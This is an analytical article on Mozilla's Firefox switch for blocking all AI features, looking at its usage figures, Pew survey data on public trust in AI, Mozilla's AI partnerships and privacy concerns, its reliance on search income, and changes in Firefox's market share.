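- The count of 200 million includes phones, which didn't have the switch until 19 May. If the percentages refer only to desktop users, all three numbers are too high.
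- Mozilla counts copies of Firefox in use, so someone with a laptop and a phone may count twice.
- It is unclear where Enzor-DeMeo put people who blocked everything and then allowed translation again. They used the switch, but they didn't turn AI off "completely".

Also, not everyone in the 3% distrusts AI. Someone may block link previews because they get in the way but be happy with the chatbot. However, Enzor-DeMeo reports that people were more likely to turn off features close to generative AI than ones like translation, which suggests that the kind of AI mattered to at least some of them.

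### Who the figures leave out

#### People who share no usage data

Mozilla can only count the choices of people who let Firefox share data. People who distrust AI probably turn off data sharing more often than others, since many of them object to AI on privacy grounds. That would make the 1% figure too low.

The size of the undercount depends on numbers that Mozilla hasn't published. As an invented example, suppose that a tenth of Firefox users share no data about their settings, and that a fifth of this group blocks all AI, compared with 1% of everyone else. The true share would be 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1%, or 2.9%, which is nearly three times the published figure. Even if everyone in that tenth blocked AI, the total would be only about 11%, so missing data alone is unlikely to hide a majority who block AI.

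The figure could also be too low because some people who block AI don't share that setting with Mozilla. Firefox has a separate daily usage ping, which tells Mozilla only that somebody is using the browser, according to Mozilla's *Manage daily usage ping data collection settings in Firefox*. If a person left the ping on but turned off other data sharing, Mozilla would count them as a user but never learn that they had blocked AI. If Enzor-DeMeo's 1% is a share of all the users Mozilla counts, these people are counted as if they had left AI on. If it is a share of only those who report their settings, this problem goes away, but the sample may be unusually trusting. Enzor-DeMeo doesn't say which it is.

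#### People who had already left

The figures cover people who still used Firefox after 24 February, so they leave out anyone who had already left over AI. Those are the people it mattered most to win back. The blogger at hidde.blog, for example, was already using a Firefox offshoot without AI in December. For this blogger, the main practical benefit of the switch was that it might make the offshoot easier to keep up to date.

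Nobody knows how many people did the same. PiunikaWeb (2026) guessed that some Firefox users had moved to Waterfox and another offshoot, Zen, both of which had become more popular. It gave no numbers, and it attributed Zen's appeal to its looks.

#### People who had no need of the switch, or never found it

One reply in the support thread listed twelve of the hidden preferences that people used before the switch existed. A user who had already changed all twelve would have seen little AI in Firefox, and so would have had less reason to look for a new setting. Mozilla may not have counted such users among the 1%.

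Others have never opened the AI controls page or don't know it exists. Mozilla announced it on its blog and technology sites covered it, but many people read neither. Enzor-DeMeo didn't say how many users had seen the page. If only 5% had, then 1% would be a fifth of those who had, which would make the switch look popular.

Leaving the blocking switch off doesn't amount to approval of AI, mainly because most of Firefox's AI features do nothing until the user opts in, so people can ignore them without blocking them. Enzor-DeMeo agrees that it would be a mistake to conclude that people love AI. The number of people who opted in to each feature is missing. If 1% had blocked AI and 2% had used the chatbot, for example, the sensible conclusion would be that most people didn't care either way.

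### Whether an unused switch can still matter

Enzor-DeMeo thinks people mainly want "a way out", even if they never take it. This is plausible, since a customer may prefer a phone contract they can cancel at any time and still keep it for ten years. A Firefox user may tolerate a chatbot button more easily knowing that one setting would remove it, and may worry less about the next update.

The 1% figure can't support this reading, because few people would use the switch whether they valued it as a guarantee or didn't care about it at all. Enzor-DeMeo needed other evidence, such as a survey asking users whether the switch had affected their trust in Mozilla, or a comparison of how long people kept using Firefox with and without knowing about it, but the essay contains neither.

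What it does offer is a survey of the American public.

### What Pew found

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, questioned 5,119 adults in the United States for the survey and published the results in June as *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Enzor-DeMeo correctly cites its findings that about half of adults use AI chatbots and that 59% are not confident that American companies will develop and use AI responsibly.

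| Finding | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Use AI chatbots | 49% |
| Use them every day | 24% |
| Not confident in US companies on AI | 59% |
| Expect AI to be bad for society over 20 years | 40% |
| Expect it to be good for society | 16% |
| Think AI is advancing too quickly | 63% |
| Think AI will make their personal information less secure | 71% |

Many people both use AI and distrust it. Among adults, 49% use chatbots and 71% expect AI to make their data less secure. These shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of adults belong to both groups. Adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society, at 48%, although younger adults use AI more. People who use AI despite distrusting it may have little use for a switch that blocks all of it. Firefox also has a menu for each feature, which suits them better. This is consistent with usage, since three times as many users turn off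 specific features as turn off all of them.

Distrust of the companies was also no higher than in 2024, when Gottfried and colleagues found the same 59%. It hadn't fallen either, even though chatbot use rose from 33% to 49% over that period. The question about chatbots changed slightly between the surveys.

The contrast between 59% and 1% is less striking than it looks. Pew asked about companies and society, and a person can answer "not confident" and still want their browser to translate a page. Pew also surveyed only Americans, while Firefox has users all over the world. The survey ran from 17 to 23 February, ending the day before Mozilla released the switch. It shows that Mozilla had a great many people to win over, but not whether it succeeded.

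### Mozilla's AI work since the launch

Mozilla kept adding AI features to Firefox despite the backlash, and in the second half of 2026 it signed up two companies to help with them.

On 18 August, Mozilla announced a partnership with Exa, the search company that Smart Window uses to look things up on the web. Exa also helps power Quick Answers on iPhones. Mozilla's *Firefox and Exa* (2026) explains that Mozilla prefers such partners to building a closed AI system of its own.

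On 16 September Mozilla announced another partnership, this one with Mistral, a French AI company. It added the Mistral Small 4 model to Smart Window in the United States and Canada, and began to offer Smart Window in France, in French. Users in France may now find an entry for Smart Window on the AI controls page. Mistral expects the United Kingdom and Germany to follow later in the year. Mistral wrote in its post that its models now power Smart Window, which makes them sound like the only option, but Mozilla says users can still choose among many models.

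Outside the browser, Mozilla also plans to spend up to $1.4 billion of its reserves on start-ups and nonprofits that build "trustworthy AI", according to ContentGrip's *Firefox will let you block all generative AI features*, which cites CNBC. ContentGrip is a marketing blog, but if the figure is about right, it is more than twice Mozilla's yearly income in the accounts for 2021–22.

Mozilla defends its AI plan by arguing that AI is coming to browsers anyway. If Firefox stays out, it says, a few large companies will own the browser, the search engine and the model, and users will have no alternative. Kontos, the Waterfox developer, rejected the plan but in December expressed sympathy for Mozilla's position and called the threat from AI browsers real.

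The argument is reasonable, but it appeals mainly to people who want better AI. Each new partnership reminds those who want less of it where Mozilla is putting its effort, even if they have turned AI off in their own browser. The switch lets them avoid the results, but it also makes it easier for Mozilla to add more AI, because the company can answer any complaint about a new feature by pointing to the switch. Users who object only to AI on their own screens lose nothing from this, but anyone who doesn't want to support AI development at all would have to choose another browser.

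### The privacy objection to the Mistral partnership

In the September blog post, Kontos mentions a "warning flag" over the partnership's privacy policy without repeating the details, but Kontos usually objects that browsing data goes to outside companies.

Mozilla's privacy notice for Smart Window shows how much data can leave the computer. When a user asks the assistant a question, Firefox may look through the titles and addresses in the browsing history, open some of those pages in the background and add their content to the request. The request then goes through Mozilla's relay to the company that runs the model. Unless the user turns memories off, Mozilla's server also works out their interests from their browsing, including in ordinary windows but not private ones, and Firefox stores the results on the computer.

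The relay hides the user's IP address. Mozilla says it never keeps chat logs without permission and never trains models on these conversations. According to Mistral, partners also agree to keep no data afterwards.

These promises are better than Google's terms for Gemini in Chrome, under which Google keeps chats for at least 72 hours. But users have to take them on trust, and hiding a user's internet address does little to conceal who they are if the request contains the text of a page with their name on it.

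The objection is therefore a good reason for a cautious person to avoid Smart Window, or to connect it to a model that runs on their own computer. The switch blocks Smart Window too, so the objection doesn't count against it. But it does weaken Mozilla's claim to be the company that people can trust with AI, because anyone who came to Firefox for that reason now has to read a second privacy notice.

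According to eWeek's *Firefox 155 Expands AI, but Enterprise Controls Still Have Mobile Gaps*, Firefox summarises pages with Apple Intelligence on newer iPhones and with a Mozilla-hosted Mistral model on other supported devices.

### Why search income matters

Mozilla depends for most of its money on Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. In Mozilla's 2021–22 accounts, $510 million of its $593 million in revenue (86%) came from Google, according to Fortune (2024). The share may have changed since then, and Mozilla has been trying to find other sources of income.

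This income has also been at legal risk. In 2024 an American judge ruled that Google had unlawfully kept a monopoly in search, and in September 2025 the judge imposed six years of restrictions on Google. The case is now before an appeals court. In a brief filed there, Mozilla warned that users could lose a browser that takes privacy seriously and that large technology companies could gain power as a result, according to TechCentral.ie.

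Search income helps explain why Mozilla both develops AI features and lets users block them. If people start asking an assistant what they used to type into a search box, Firefox will send fewer searches to Google, and Mozilla will earn less unless it can offer its own assistant. That gives it a strong reason to keep working on AI even if many of its users dislike it. The switch costs Mozilla little because someone who blocks every AI feature still searches the web, and Mozilla still gets paid for those searches.

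Since the switch doesn't turn off Google's AI answers, a different default search engine would do more than another toggle to help people who distrust AI. Mozilla took a small step in that direction in August 2026, when it made the AI-free Startpage one of the built-in search engines in five European countries, PPC Land reported.

### Firefox's user numbers since February

If the switch had attracted many people, Firefox should have gained users or market share after February. The available figures disagree about what happened.

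| Measure | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's monthly active users | about 200 million (January 2026) | about 200 million (July 2026) |
| Cloudflare, all devices | 3.74% (February 2026, mostly before) | 3.64% (September 2026) |
| Cloudflare, desktop | 8.04% (third quarter of 2025) | 7.40% (third quarter of 2026) |
| StatCounter, all devices | 2.62% (January 2026) | 2.8% (September 2026) |
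| StatCounter, desktop | 4.26% (November 2025) | 3.79% (May), 6.11% (September), 5.64% (November 2026) |

Mozilla's own count is the only one that measures users. In January, Mozilla (2026) described the number as nearly flat at around 200 million since 2021, and the engineers gave the same figure in July. In June, PiunikaWeb found in the public data that monthly users were largely stable but daily users and new profiles were increasing. More daily users with the same monthly total would mean that people were using Firefox more often, but the data don't show why.

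StatCounter's desktop figures show the sharpest drop but are the least credible. In June they caused a small panic because they showed Firefox's share falling from 5.88% to 3.79% in eleven months. A Mozilla engineer replied that ad blockers often block StatCounter's tracking script, so it misses many Firefox users. PiunikaWeb objected that other browsers have ad blockers too. Neither point settles whether Firefox's share really fell. Ad blockers could make StatCounter understate Firefox's share every month, but they would cause a fall only if more Firefox users had started blocking the script or if StatCounter's sample had changed.

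By September, Firefox's share on StatCounter was back up to 6.11%, a rise of about 60% in four months. This is weak evidence that the switch won people over, because the rise probably has more to do with how StatCounter counts than with what people did. Cloudflare's desktop figure for Firefox slipped from 7.59% in early summer to 7.26% in September.

Even a real increase could have causes other than the switch. European Union rules now require large technology companies to show people a choice of browsers, and PC Gamer reported that Firefox had gained six million users in this way since 2024. That is three times the number who turned AI off completely. Firefox was also growing quickly on phones before the switch existed, according to Mozilla, and it was testing a new design in the summer. Anger over Chrome's 4 GB model in May may also have sent some people to Firefox. The switch could have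 helped attract them, but so could Firefox's older reputation for privacy.

A modest success would also be hard to detect. The United States has more than 250 million adults. If the switch had brought one in every hundred of them to Firefox, the browser would have gained over 2.5 million users. That would add just over 1% to Mozilla's total, too little to show in a figure the company rounds to 200 million. Firefox's numbers also rise and fall over the year, so a fair test would compare the same month in different years.

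So nobody can credit the switch with changing Firefox's user numbers, partly because they haven't clearly changed. That doesn't mean the switch failed, since without it Firefox might have lost some of the people who threatened to leave in December. Mozilla could investigate this because desktop users got the switch twelve weeks before phone users did. It could check whether desktop users became less likely to leave during those weeks, compared with phone users and with the same weeks a year earlier.
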